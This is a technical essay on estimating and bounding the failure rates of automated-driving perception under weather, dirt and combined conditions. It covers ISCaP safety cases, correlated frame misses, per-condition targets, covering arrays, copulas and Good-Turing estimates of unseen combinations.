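ISO 21448 gives an example of how to work back from a tolerable rate of harm to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. It multiplies the rate of the behaviour by the probabilities that the situation makes it dangerous, that nobody averts the accident and that harm follows. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that this formula covers only one path to the harm. They propose a sum over triggering conditions T, hazardous behaviours B and hazardous events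 E:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) P(B | T) P(E | B, T) P(harm | E, B, T)

Adding the rates for each triggering condition gives an upper bound on the total rate, because the sum counts a case twice if two conditions are present. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates four injuries per million hours, and glare causes two and fog causes three. Each rate is acceptable on its own, but their sum of five is too high.

Putze and colleagues also warn against assuming that exposures are the same for every system. A car that mainly uses motorways follows lorries more often than one that avoids them.

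A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, provide a template called ISCaP for the part that connects a detector's test results to crashes. For each type of crash, the template multiplies three quantities:

- how often the driving situation occurs
- the probability that a dangerous pattern of misperceptions occurs in that situation
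- the probability that this pattern ends in a crash

The template then splits the middle quantity by conditions that affect perception, such as weather and lighting, using the exposure-weighted sum.

Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 kilometres per hour, using the PointPillars lidar detector at 10 frames per second. Normal braking takes up to 55 frames. From physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames, can cause a collision. The tracking software loses a car only after 9 consecutive misses, so they treat 14 or more misses among the 55 frames as dangerous. If each frame has an independent probability p of a miss, the probability of that is

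P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(55 − k), for k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 55.

The KITTI data contained only clear summer days, so the special condition in the example is crowding, defined as more than 10 objects within 40 metres. The calculation for fog would be the same. The table gives the results, with upper limits at 99 per cent confidence.

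| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Limit on probability of 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.000011 | 0.000089 |

The total is about 0.0001 per approach. Crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of it, although they make up at most 4.3 per cent of frames and the detector's measured miss rate was lower in them. Their share is large because the team tested only 67 crowded frames. With so few frames, the confidence margin more than doubles the miss rate, and the formula for 14 misses magnifies the difference. If the team had measured the same miss rate of 0.045 on 1,479 crowded frames, crowded scenes would have contributed about 1 per cent.

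A condition can therefore contribute heavily to such a bound because it needs more test data, rather than because the detector performs badly in it. This would often be true of dense fog, because recordings of it are scarce.

The limit for crowded scenes is also too low. A miss rate of 0.045 in 67 frames means three misses, and Salay and colleagues calculated the margin with a normal approximation, which is unreliable for so few misses. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 0.154 instead of 0.110. That raises the total about 16-fold, to 0.0016.

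Even the published total implies a crash rate far above an acceptable one. Salay and colleagues assume one stopped car every 500 metres and a crash after every dangerous pattern of misses. At 0.0001 per approach, that gives one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or every 125 hours at 40 kilometres per hour. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate needed to match an average driver in Germany at one accident per 100,000 hours, which is about 800 times lower. The rate calculated from the published total is an upper bound based on cautious assumptions, so the true rate could be much lower, but the test results do not establish that.

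### Misses that come in runs

One assumption in the example is not cautious. The formula treats misses in successive frames as independent. If all frames in an approach instead succeeded or failed together, the probability of 14 or more misses would equal the miss rate for a single frame:

0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.07

This is 700 times the published total and would allow a crash every 7 kilometres. A worse case is possible. With an average miss rate of 0.067, not every approach can have 14 misses, but 26 per cent of them could have exactly 14.

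Moderate dependence between frames is enough to change the result. Suppose dirt on the lidar window raises the miss rate to 50 per cent in one approach out of 20, and the miss rate in the others is 4.4 per cent. The average is still 6.7 per cent. But nearly every approach with the dirty window has 14 or more misses, so the probability of that many misses in an approach is about 5 per cent, whereas the formula for independent frames gives about 1 in 87,000.

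Fog and dirt cause this kind of dependence because they last much longer than the 5.5 seconds of braking, so all frames in an approach are taken through almost the same fog or dirt.

Fog also concentrates the misses at the start of the approach, when the stopped car is farthest away. With the hardest braking assumed in the example, the moving car needs about 22 metres to stop. If fog hides the stopped car until it is 20 metres away, even perfect detection from then on comes too late. The tracking software cannot help either, because it can bridge a gap only after the detector has found the car at least once. In a similar example in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), the model tolerates 16 missed frames if the system has already detected the stopped car, but only 7 if it has not.

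Salay and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They suggest treating errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but not errors caused by a car's reflective surface, which stays the same throughout the approach. They also expect a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Independence is plausible for errors caused by single raindrops, which change from frame to frame, but less so for errors caused by the rain rate or a wet road, which stay much the same.

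Simulations confirm that the number of consecutive missed frames matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the duration of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than how often the system detected the other vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima removed a stopped car from the detector's output for different numbers of consecutive frames and repeated each simulation 100 times. There were no collisions with 23 missed frames, collisions in 17 per cent of simulations with 24, and collisions in all of them with 27.

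Assuming that frames fail independently can also lead engineers to overestimate the benefit of improving the tracking software. Suppose the car in the lidar example could tolerate 23 misses out of 56 frames. The limit on the probability of a dangerous pattern would fall from 0.0001 to less than one in ten billion if frames failed independently, but would stay at 0.07 if they failed together.

Assuming independence can also make the result too high. If the miss rate in the lidar example is above about 20 per cent, independent misses reach 14 in more approaches than misses that all occur together. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied ISCaP to a camera detector with a miss rate of 0.23 and used this figure directly, as if all frames in an approach failed together. The formula for independent frames would have given 0.38.

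One remedy is to narrow the conditions. An engineer who treats a dirty sensor as a separate condition, with its own exposure and miss rate, removes the dependence caused by mixing clean and dirty sensors. A better remedy is to count whole approaches instead of frames and measure how many contain a dangerous run, but this takes far more data. By the 3/n rule, showing that at most 1 in 10,000 approaches is dangerous takes 30,000 independent approaches without a dangerous run. With one approach every 500 metres, that is 15,000 kilometres of driving. If all of it had to be in dense fog, and such fog occurred 0.1 per cent of the time, a fleet would have to drive 15 million kilometres.

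### Setting a target for each condition

Because fog is rare, the target rate in fog can be much less strict than the overall target. If fog may contribute at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall probability and occurs 0.1 per cent of the time, up to 1 in 100 foggy approaches can be dangerous without exceeding that limit. Demonstrating that the rate in fog is low enough then takes about 300 approaches instead of 30,000.

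Myers and Saigol use the same division to set a target for each type of scenario:

acceptable failures per encounter = tolerable failures per hour / encounters per hour

A fixed tolerable failure rate allows a system to be more dangerous in rarer conditions. Suppose the tolerable rate is one serious failure in 10 million hours. A system that meets a fog bank every 1,000 hours is then allowed to fail in 1 of every 10,000 fog banks. If it meets one only every 100,000 hours, it can fail in 1 of every 100.

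This may be acceptable in terms of total injuries, but not for the people in the fog. ISO 21448, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, requires that the remaining risk meet the acceptance criteria and that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A detector that misses 40 per cent of pedestrians in fog could meet the first requirement and still fail the second. Developers therefore need to limit both the failure rate within each condition and that condition's contribution to the total.

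Myers and Saigol apply the tolerable rate to each type of scenario separately, so a developer who splits fog into ten visibility bands could have ten times as many failures in fog and still pass. Dividing a fixed total among the conditions prevents this. ISCaP treats its overall limit as a risk budget of this kind.

The same miss rate can also cause more harm in some places than in others. In Popov and colleagues' model, a perception failure while driving fast added more risk of a serious accident between junctions than at them. At low speed, where the model includes only minor accidents, failures at junctions added more risk. A target miss rate for rain might therefore need to be stricter on fast roads. However, the model assumes the system overlooks a hazard for only 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average. That may suit brief misses but not mud on a lens, which can hide a hazard throughout the encounter.

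In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested separate targets for each type of weather on real images. They allowed a YOLOv8 detector to miss an average of 20 per cent of the objects in an image. The detector gives each object a confidence score and accepts those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

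The detector performed much worse at night. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects. Separate thresholds brought this back to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to respond to by braking. A target much stricter than 20 per cent was impossible, because the detector did not find 11 to 18 per cent of objects at any threshold.

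The thresholds come from conformal risk control, a method that adds a correction for small samples. With n test images from a condition and an average miss rate R in them, the threshold must satisfy

n R / (n + 1) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ target

A target of 0.1 per cent therefore needs at least 999 images from that condition, even with no misses. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the test images as closely as the test images resemble each other. A thousand images from only three fog banks would not meet this assumption, even though they satisfy the formula, because the next fog bank could be denser than all three.

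### Leaving the operational design domain

If a system cannot meet its target in dense fog, the developers can exclude dense fog from its ODD. The vehicle must then detect the fog and slow down, stop or hand over control. Fog still contributes to the failure rate:

contribution = e [(1 − d) u + d h]

Here e is the exposure to fog, and d is the share of foggy time in which the vehicle has detected the fog and responded. The probability of failure is u before the vehicle responds and h afterwards.

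With an exposure of 0.1 per cent and a 40 per cent miss rate, fog contributes 0.04 percentage points to the overall miss rate. If the vehicle detects 90 per cent of the fog and slows down, which lowers the miss rate in that fog to 2 per cent, the contribution falls to 0.006 points. But the undetected fog may be the densest, especially if the vehicle uses the same camera to detect both fog and pedestrians. If the miss rate there is 90 per cent, the contribution is 0.011 points, almost twice as much.

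Detection delay also matters. A vehicle that takes 10 seconds to detect a half-hour fog bank fails to detect it for only 0.6 per cent of that time, but it is still at full speed during those seconds. NHTSA's Tesla investigation concerns delays of this kind.

To use Taylor and colleagues' thresholds, a vehicle must detect the current weather, which is difficult. Their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog.

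Salvi and colleagues tested whether software could recognise the situations in which their detector fails. They grouped BDD100K images by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, excluded two of the ten groups from the ODD, and assumed that another program would detect when the car left it. Within the remaining groups, they tested monitors that predict from the same information whether the detector has missed a stopped car ahead:

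| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Salvi and colleagues' fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The percentages of misses caught can be calculated from the published scores. The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses only by rejecting most images, and the fuzzy rules caught none. Salvi and colleagues say there was no improvement because the exclusions had left little for a monitor to improve. Even so, 0.5 per cent of the images contained a dangerous miss that the fuzzy rules did not catch, about ten times the limit in their safety case.

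A monitor can also look for the detector's mistakes without identifying the weather. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a detector has missed a person in an image, which could catch failures in weather that nobody listed. However, *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that a monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of its errors. The failure rate therefore has to include the detector errors that the monitor misses, and tests must measure the detector and monitor together. Suppose a detector misses 40 per cent of pedestrians in fog, and a monitor overlooks 10 per cent of such errors on average across all weather. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of 4 per cent in fog, but if the monitor overlooks half of the errors in fog, the correct rate is 20 per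 cent.

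## Why combinations of conditions are hard to cover

The exposure-weighted sum needs a frequency and a failure probability for combinations of conditions as well as for each condition alone. A detector that works in daytime rain and on clear nights may still fail on a rainy night. There are too many combinations to test, and some have never appeared in any recording. An engineer cannot work out their frequencies or effects from those of the separate conditions.

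### Too many combinations to test

Suppose an engineer describes the conditions with eight factors, such as fog, rain, ambient light, glare and lens dirt, and divides each factor into five levels. This gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Testing each on 100 scenes would take about 39 million images, and a ninth factor would multiply that by five.

A covering array is a much smaller set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any two factors, or for any three or more. Eight factors with five levels each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so a pairwise array has to include 700 combinations. Each test sets all eight factors and so includes 28 of these combinations, which means at least 700 / 28 = 25 tests are needed. The same calculation gives at least 125 tests for triples.

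These minimums assume that no combination appears twice, which is possible with six five-level factors but not with eight. The last column of the table comes from Colbourn and colleagues (2010). The lower number is a proven minimum, and the upper one is the size of the smallest array they knew of.

| Array includes | Combinations to include | Minimum without repetition | Tests for eight factors |
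|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 700 | 25 | 29 to 33 |
| Every triple | 7,000 | 125 | 145 to 185 |
| Every group of four | 43,750 | 625 | 675 to 1,245 |
| Every group of five | 175,000 | 3,125 | 3,130 to 5,954 |

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied covering arrays to images for testing perception. They started from a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car, and described it with ten factors, including the time of day, fog, rain, the road surface and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. The values of these factors form 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after excluding those in which a wet or icy road has no reflections. A program covered every pair of values with 21 tests and every triple with 73.

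Collecting images without a plan is less efficient. When the team drew 21 tests at random, they missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs. Fifty random tests missed about three, and even 100 sometimes missed one or two. Images from ordinary driving would probably miss more, because ice and fog are much rarer on real roads than in a random draw from a list.

Gladisch and colleagues also measured how many pairs existing datasets cover. Because the datasets lacked detailed descriptions of the conditions, the team recorded whether each class of object was present in an image. The Cityscapes training images covered 89.8 per cent of the pairs, and 10,557 images from A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi, covered 96.4 per cent. "Rain dirt" was among the A2D2 classes with the most gaps. Some gaps mean little, because if a class appears in every image, no image can cover the pairs that require its absence.

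Adding a factor later can require few extra tests. In a model of road layouts with 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations, 420 tests covered every pair of factor values. These tests all had normal road friction. When friction was added as a factor with four levels, 63 more tests were enough to cover the new pairs.

Covering arrays come from software testing, where they work well because few bugs depend on many factors at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures it examined, and progressively fewer involved three or more. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six factors or fewer.

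Neural networks may not follow this pattern. A software bug usually appears whenever its triggering combination occurs, but a network can miss a pedestrian in one rainy night scene and detect one in another. If a combination causes a miss in 10 per cent of scenes, a single test has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 29 different scenes. A pairwise array of 33 tests would then need 957 images, still a small number.

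A covering array also doesn't show how often the system would fail on the road, because each level appears in about a fifth of the tests no matter how rare it is in real driving. If the lowest level of each factor means that the condition is absent, a typical test combines six conditions, which hardly ever occur together on the road. When such a test fails, the engineer has to find out which of the six caused the failure.

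### Frequencies that depend on each other

Suppose heavy rain falls 2 per cent of the time, it is night 30 per cent of the time, and the lens is dirty 1 per cent of the time. If the three are independent, they coincide for

0.02 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.006 per cent of the time

Suppose heavy rain falls during 0.6 per cent of driving time and the lens is dirty during 1 per cent. If the two are independent, they coincide 0.006 per cent of the time, or about 7 minutes a year for a vehicle that drives 2,000 hours a year. If heavy rain makes a dirty lens ten times as likely as it is on average, they coincide 0.06 per cent of the time, or 72 minutes a year.

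The separate frequencies are the same in both cases, provided that the lens is dirty 0.8 per cent of the time when there is no heavy rain. Longer records of each condition on its own would therefore not show which result is right. Given these three frequencies, the conditions could occur together anywhere from zero to 1 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, the lens would be dirty only on rainy nights. The factor of ten is invented, and the real one could be below one, because heavy rain can wash mud off a lens, although spray from a wet road also dirties it.

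An engineer therefore needs a joint model, which gives how often each combination of conditions occurs. A complete table of these frequencies would have 390,625 entries, far too many to fill from a log.

A Bayesian network, like the one Adee and colleagues built for lidar, needs fewer numbers because each factor depends directly on only a few others. If each of the eight factors has at most two parents, 624 numbers are enough. But if the experts leave out the arrow from rain to lens dirt, and no other path connects the two, the network will give 0.006 per cent even if the true figure is 0.06 per cent.

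The data must include each factor together with its parents. Adee and colleagues had about 20,000 records. If those were independent, a combination that occurs 0.06 per cent of the time would appear about 12 times, and one that occurs 0.006 per cent of the time about once. Dividing the factors more finely leaves fewer records for each combination. The team chose its 20 by 10 metre cells partly so that every cell had enough data to fill its tables.

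A copula separates the frequencies of the conditions from the dependence between them. For two quantities, such as rain rate and the dirty share of the lens, Sklar's theorem states that

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁(x) is the probability that the first quantity is at most x, F₂(y) is the same for the second, and F(x, y) is the probability that both hold. The copula C is the function that gives F(x, y) from F₁(x) and F₂(y). To fit one, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) estimates each distribution separately and then the dependence between the quantities. In its example, another road user intrudes into the vehicle's path. The correlation between the offset and the depth of the intrusion was 0.24, while that between the intruder's orientation and the vehicle's own speed was −0.01. The framework uses a Gaussian copula, which describes dependence with one correlation for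 each pair of quantities, so eight factors would need 28 correlations.

This method suits weather because an engineer can take the distribution of rain from decades of station records and estimate only the correlations from a shorter vehicle log, although that log must record the conditions together. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses copulas when samples from each distribution are available but joint samples are not. Separate samples do not determine the copula, so the engineer must assume one or calculate the result for the worst plausible one. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) fits copulas to recorded traffic and notes that adding weather or visibility would take more hours of recording.

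The choice of copula matters most for extreme conditions. Suppose two conditions each reach a severe level 1 per cent of the time. If they are independent, both are severe 0.01 per cent of the time. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.13 per cent. A t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes more likely, gives 0.29 per cent. The expected number of joint cases in 1,000 independent episodes is 1.3 under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 under the t copula, so it would hardly be possible to distinguish them with a log of that size.

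A single correlation can also hide opposite effects. If rain dirties the lens in dense traffic but cleans it on an empty road, the overall correlation between rain and lens dirt could be close to zero. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (2025) uses a copula built from several overlapping Gaussian distributions, which can represent such patterns. The paper applies it to two traffic scenarios from a United Nations regulation, not to weather.

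Resampling recorded days needs no formula for how the conditions depend on each other. A program draws whole days at random from a log and replays the rain, light and dirt as the vehicles recorded them. This preserves dependences nobody thought of and the order of events, such as mud that stays on the lens after the rain stops. However, every factor has to be in the same log, and the method cannot produce a combination that the log lacks.

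The number of recorded days also limits the precision of frequency estimates. If a combination occurs on 3 of 365 recorded days, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 days a year. Recording with 100 vehicles in the same city would narrow this range only a little, because they all drive in the same weather.

### Effects that do not add up

Let L(A) be the performance a system loses, compared with clean data, when condition A is present. The interaction between A and B is the joint loss minus the separate losses:

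I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in clean images, 10 per cent through a dusty lens and 12 per cent in low sun. The separate losses are 8 and 10 percentage points. If the detector misses 60 per cent when the sun shines on the dusty lens, the joint loss is 58 points, which is 40 more than the sum of the separate losses. This positive interaction, called amplification, occurs because the dust scatters sunlight over the whole image.

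A negative interaction is called masking here because one condition hides part of the other's effect. Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in clean images, dense fog hides 70 per cent of them and mud hides 20 per cent. If the two conditions act independently, the detector finds 0.30 × 0.80 = 24 per cent of pedestrians and misses 76 per cent. Adding the separate losses would give 90 per cent, so the interaction is −14 percentage points. It is negative even though neither condition influences the other, because some of the mud covers people whom the fog had already hidden.

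The sign of an interaction can depend on what the engineer measures. In the earlier lidar example, an aged laser reduced the range by 13 metres, a dust film by 24 metres, and both together by 34 metres. The interaction in metres is −3, which is slight masking. But the range fell below the 90 metres the vehicle needed only when both were present, so the interaction is amplification if the engineer measures whether the lidar passes.

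Masking also weakens covering arrays. If the densest fog makes every detection fail, a failed test in that fog gives no information about the other seven factors. In a pairwise array of 33 tests, about seven would contain the densest fog. If the only test with rain at night is one of those seven, the array formally covers the pair but cannot reveal its effect.

Calculating the interaction between two conditions requires four scores from the same scenes: one for the clean scenes, one for each condition alone, and one for both, with each condition at the same severity alone as in combination. Published experiments with combined conditions often lack one of these scores.

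In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues tested three networks that choose a steering angle from a camera image. They started with 70 image changes of seven kinds, such as blur, brightness and rotation, and kept only those that altered each network's steering by at most 2.5 degrees. They then combined the remaining changes in pairwise arrays. For one image, 29 of the 121 combinations altered the steering of a network called Autumn by more than 2.5 degrees, and 95 did so for one called Chauffeur.

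A network can therefore pass when each change is tested separately and still fail when the changes occur together. This does not prove that the changes amplify each other, because seven changes that each alter the steering by up to 2.5 degrees could together alter it by up to 17.5 degrees without interacting. The results also depend on the network. For 8 of the 19 images, no combination altered the steering of the third network, Rambo, by more than 2.5 degrees.

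A more recent benchmark, *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests how well models that process images and text answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in indoor scenes. It has 1,102 questions and nine kinds of degradation, and a further experiment mixes two or three kinds. Each mixture has one main degradation at the benchmark's usual strength and one or two milder ones. The table gives scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 49.1 on clean images and 42.1 on average with a single degradation. The last column gives its lowest score with any one of the listed degradations alone at the usual strength.

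| Mixture | Score for the mixture | Lowest single score |
|---|---|---|
| Low light, motion blur, low resolution | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| Water drops, motion blur, low light | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| Haze, low resolution, motion blur | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| Defocus, compression | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Motion blur, defocus, low resolution | 39.8 | 38.4 |
| Overexposure, motion blur | 44.7 | 40.1 |

The mixtures averaged 37.0, about 5 points below the single degradations. Four of the six mixtures scored lower than any of their components alone, even though some components were milder in the mixture. Zhou and colleagues did not score the milder versions separately, so the interactions remain unknown.

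The lowest scores are also close to a floor. The same model scored 33.5 with no image, so a mixture of conditions can hardly push its score much lower. At the usual strength, low light, motion blur and low resolution lowered the score by 13.0, 9.0 and 7.8 points. Adding these losses gives a predicted score of 19.3 for the mixture. The actual score was 31.5 because it had little room to fall further, but the gap could be mistaken for strong masking.

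Further training on the SpaceDG data raised the average score on mixed degradations from 37.0 to 62.4, although each training image had only one degradation. Much of this gain may come from practice with the questions, because a model trained on clean images scored about 65 on single degradations, almost as high as the model trained on degraded images, which scored 66.1.

### The order of the operators

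Corruption operators must be applied in the order the light encounters the effects, because the wrong order can make a test far too easy. In the earlier fog example, the black car was only 9 brightness steps darker than the horizon at 50 metres. Sensor noise of 10 steps nearly hides the car. If a program adds the noise before the fog, the fog operator shrinks the noise to 0.5 steps. The car's contrast is then 18 times the noise, so a detector would find it easily.

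*SpaceDG* simulates image degradation partly in the order it arises as light travels from the scene through the camera. It calculates haze from scene depth, applies low light and sensor noise before the display curve, and compresses the finished image.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied blur, brightness, contrast and geometric changes in different orders and found that the order barely affected the steering. Several of these changes give nearly the same image in either order. The finding does not extend to noise, saturation or distance-dependent fog.

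### Searching for the worst combinations

If the effects of three conditions depend only on pairs, an engineer can estimate their joint loss from smaller tests:

L(A, B, C) ≈ L(A) + L(B) + L(C) + I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C)

If each of eight factors can be absent or at one of four levels, testing every combination would take 390,625 tests. Testing only the clean input, each condition alone and each pair of conditions would take 481 tests (1, 32 and 448 respectively), but would miss any failure that appears only when three or more conditions occur together. *TestifAI* (2026) also estimates the effects of larger combinations from those of smaller ones.

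Another approach, used in *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), is to search for the combinations that lower a network's accuracy the most while changing the input the least. The image test used 10,000 small photographs of everyday objects and four corruptions: speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. Each corruption had five severity levels and could also be absent, so there were 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

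A combination belongs to the target list, called the Pareto front, if no other combination is at least as good on both measures and better on one. To find this list, the search works as follows:

1. It tests 110 random combinations.
2. It ranks them by both measures and favours those that differ from the rest.
3. It mixes and slightly alters the severities of the best ones to create new combinations.
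4. It tests these and repeats the process until it reaches its budget.

Arif and colleagues also tested all 1,296 combinations to establish the true list. It had 27 entries, and 18 of them contained more than one corruption. With a different measure of similarity between images, 23 of the 27 contained more than one. A benchmark that applies one corruption at a time would have missed most of the list.

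The search saved a moderate amount of testing. Across the image test and three others with text and code, it found the full list after testing 35.8 to 89.3 per cent of the combinations, up to 2.15 times sooner than other searches that also found the full list. At 35.8 per cent, eight factors with five levels each would still require about 140,000 tests, although a larger space might not need the same share.

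The search also doesn't account for how often conditions occur. Dense fog at night changes an image greatly, so it gets a low similarity score, but it could be common in a port. Developers can use the list to find and fix weaknesses, but not to calculate a failure rate.

### Conditions that weaken several sensors at once

Developers combine cameras, lidars and radars partly so that one sensor can compensate for another. This works less well when the same condition affects several of them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 60 per cent in dense fog, and dense fog occurs 1 per cent of the time. Each then misses 2.58 per cent on average. Multiplying the two averages suggests that both miss the same pedestrian 0.07 per cent of the time.

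The correct calculation treats clear air and fog separately. If the sensors fail independently within each condition, both miss the pedestrian for

0.99 × 0.02² + 0.01 × 0.60² = 0.40 per cent of the time

This is six times the first result, and fog accounts for 90 per cent of it. The true figure could be higher, because the densest patches of fog affect both sensors.

Dirt and maintenance create similar links. One splash can cover a camera and a lidar mounted side by side, and an empty washer tank leaves both dirty. A simulation has to include these shared causes. If it draws fog density independently for the camera and the lidar, dense fog will affect both sensors at once far too rarely.

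Sensors can lose different information in the same weather. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fog, which blurs camera images but weakens lidar returns mainly at long range. The paper's network separates features that both sensors can provide, such as an object's position and size, from those that only one can. If one sensor loses some of the shared features, the network can recover them from the other. Trained only on clean data, it was more accurate than recent competitors on every kind of corruption in the tests, including those that affected both sensors. The joint effect of fog on a camera and a lidar therefore depends on how the software combines their data.

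A system that combines camera and lidar data may not cope better with sensor failures just because it is more accurate on clean data. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that use both sensors to map lane lines and road edges. It used 13 sets of sensor failures, seven affecting one sensor and six affecting both. On clean data, a network called HIMap scored 74.3 and one called MapTR scored 62.5. Across the failures, HIMap kept an average of 41.7 per cent of its score, or about 31 points, while MapTR kept 57.1 per cent, or about 36 points. These were failures such as crashed cameras and missing lidar echoes, so the ranking could differ in fog or snow.

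### Combinations that nobody has seen

A log can be used to estimate how often a fleet will meet a combination that is not in it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during wartime codebreaking. If a log contains N independent episodes, and N₁ combinations occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

P(the next episode has a new combination) ≈ N₁ / N

If 120 combinations each occur only once in a log of 10,000 episodes, the estimated chance that the next episode has a new combination is 1.2 per cent. When one episode is removed from the log, its combination is missing from the rest only if it occurred once, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 episodes.

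The estimate is fairly precise with this much data. If another 60 combinations occurred exactly twice, its 95 per cent range is about 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. The fleet should meet a new combination about 12 times in the next 1,000 episodes.

The episodes have to be independent. If an engineer counts images instead of episodes, and every episode contributes 100 images of the same combination, no combination appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero however many combinations are missing from the log.

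In Zhu's workshops, experts found 122 difficult conditions, 107 of which came up in only one driving scene. If the other 15 came up twice each, there were 137 mentions in total, and the chance that the next mention would be of a new condition was 107 / 137 = 78 per cent. This figure is approximate because experts do not name conditions independently.

The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new combinations are. Suppose developers allow one dangerous episode in 100,000. If 1.2 per cent of episodes have a new combination, the system can fail in no more than 1 in 1,200 of them to meet that limit, even if it never fails elsewhere. Nobody can test this directly, because the combinations are unknown.

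A vehicle could instead detect that its current combination of conditions was not tested, and slow down. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, suggest using combinatorial testing to work out where a model's operating envelope ends and how to tell when the model is leaving it. To do this for weather and dirt, the vehicle would have to measure the relevant factors reliably while driving.

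The estimated chance of meeting a new combination also depends on how finely the engineer divides the conditions, even when the weather is the same. With two levels per factor instead of five, there are 256 combinations, and perhaps three of them would occur exactly once in the same 10,000 episodes. The estimate would then fall to 0.03 per cent. With exact measurements of rain rate, visibility and light, no two episodes would be identical, and the estimate would be 100 per cent. Finer levels also require more tests. A pairwise array needs at least 25 tests with five levels per factor and at least 100 with ten.

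A sensible place for a boundary is where the failure rate changes. If a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians at visibilities of both 500 and 800 metres, a boundary between the two adds combinations that make no difference to safety. If it misses 5 per cent at 150 metres and 40 per cent at 80 metres, a single level for everything below 200 metres is too coarse, because a vehicle driven only in fog with 150-metre visibility would be recorded as having already covered fog with 80-metre visibility.
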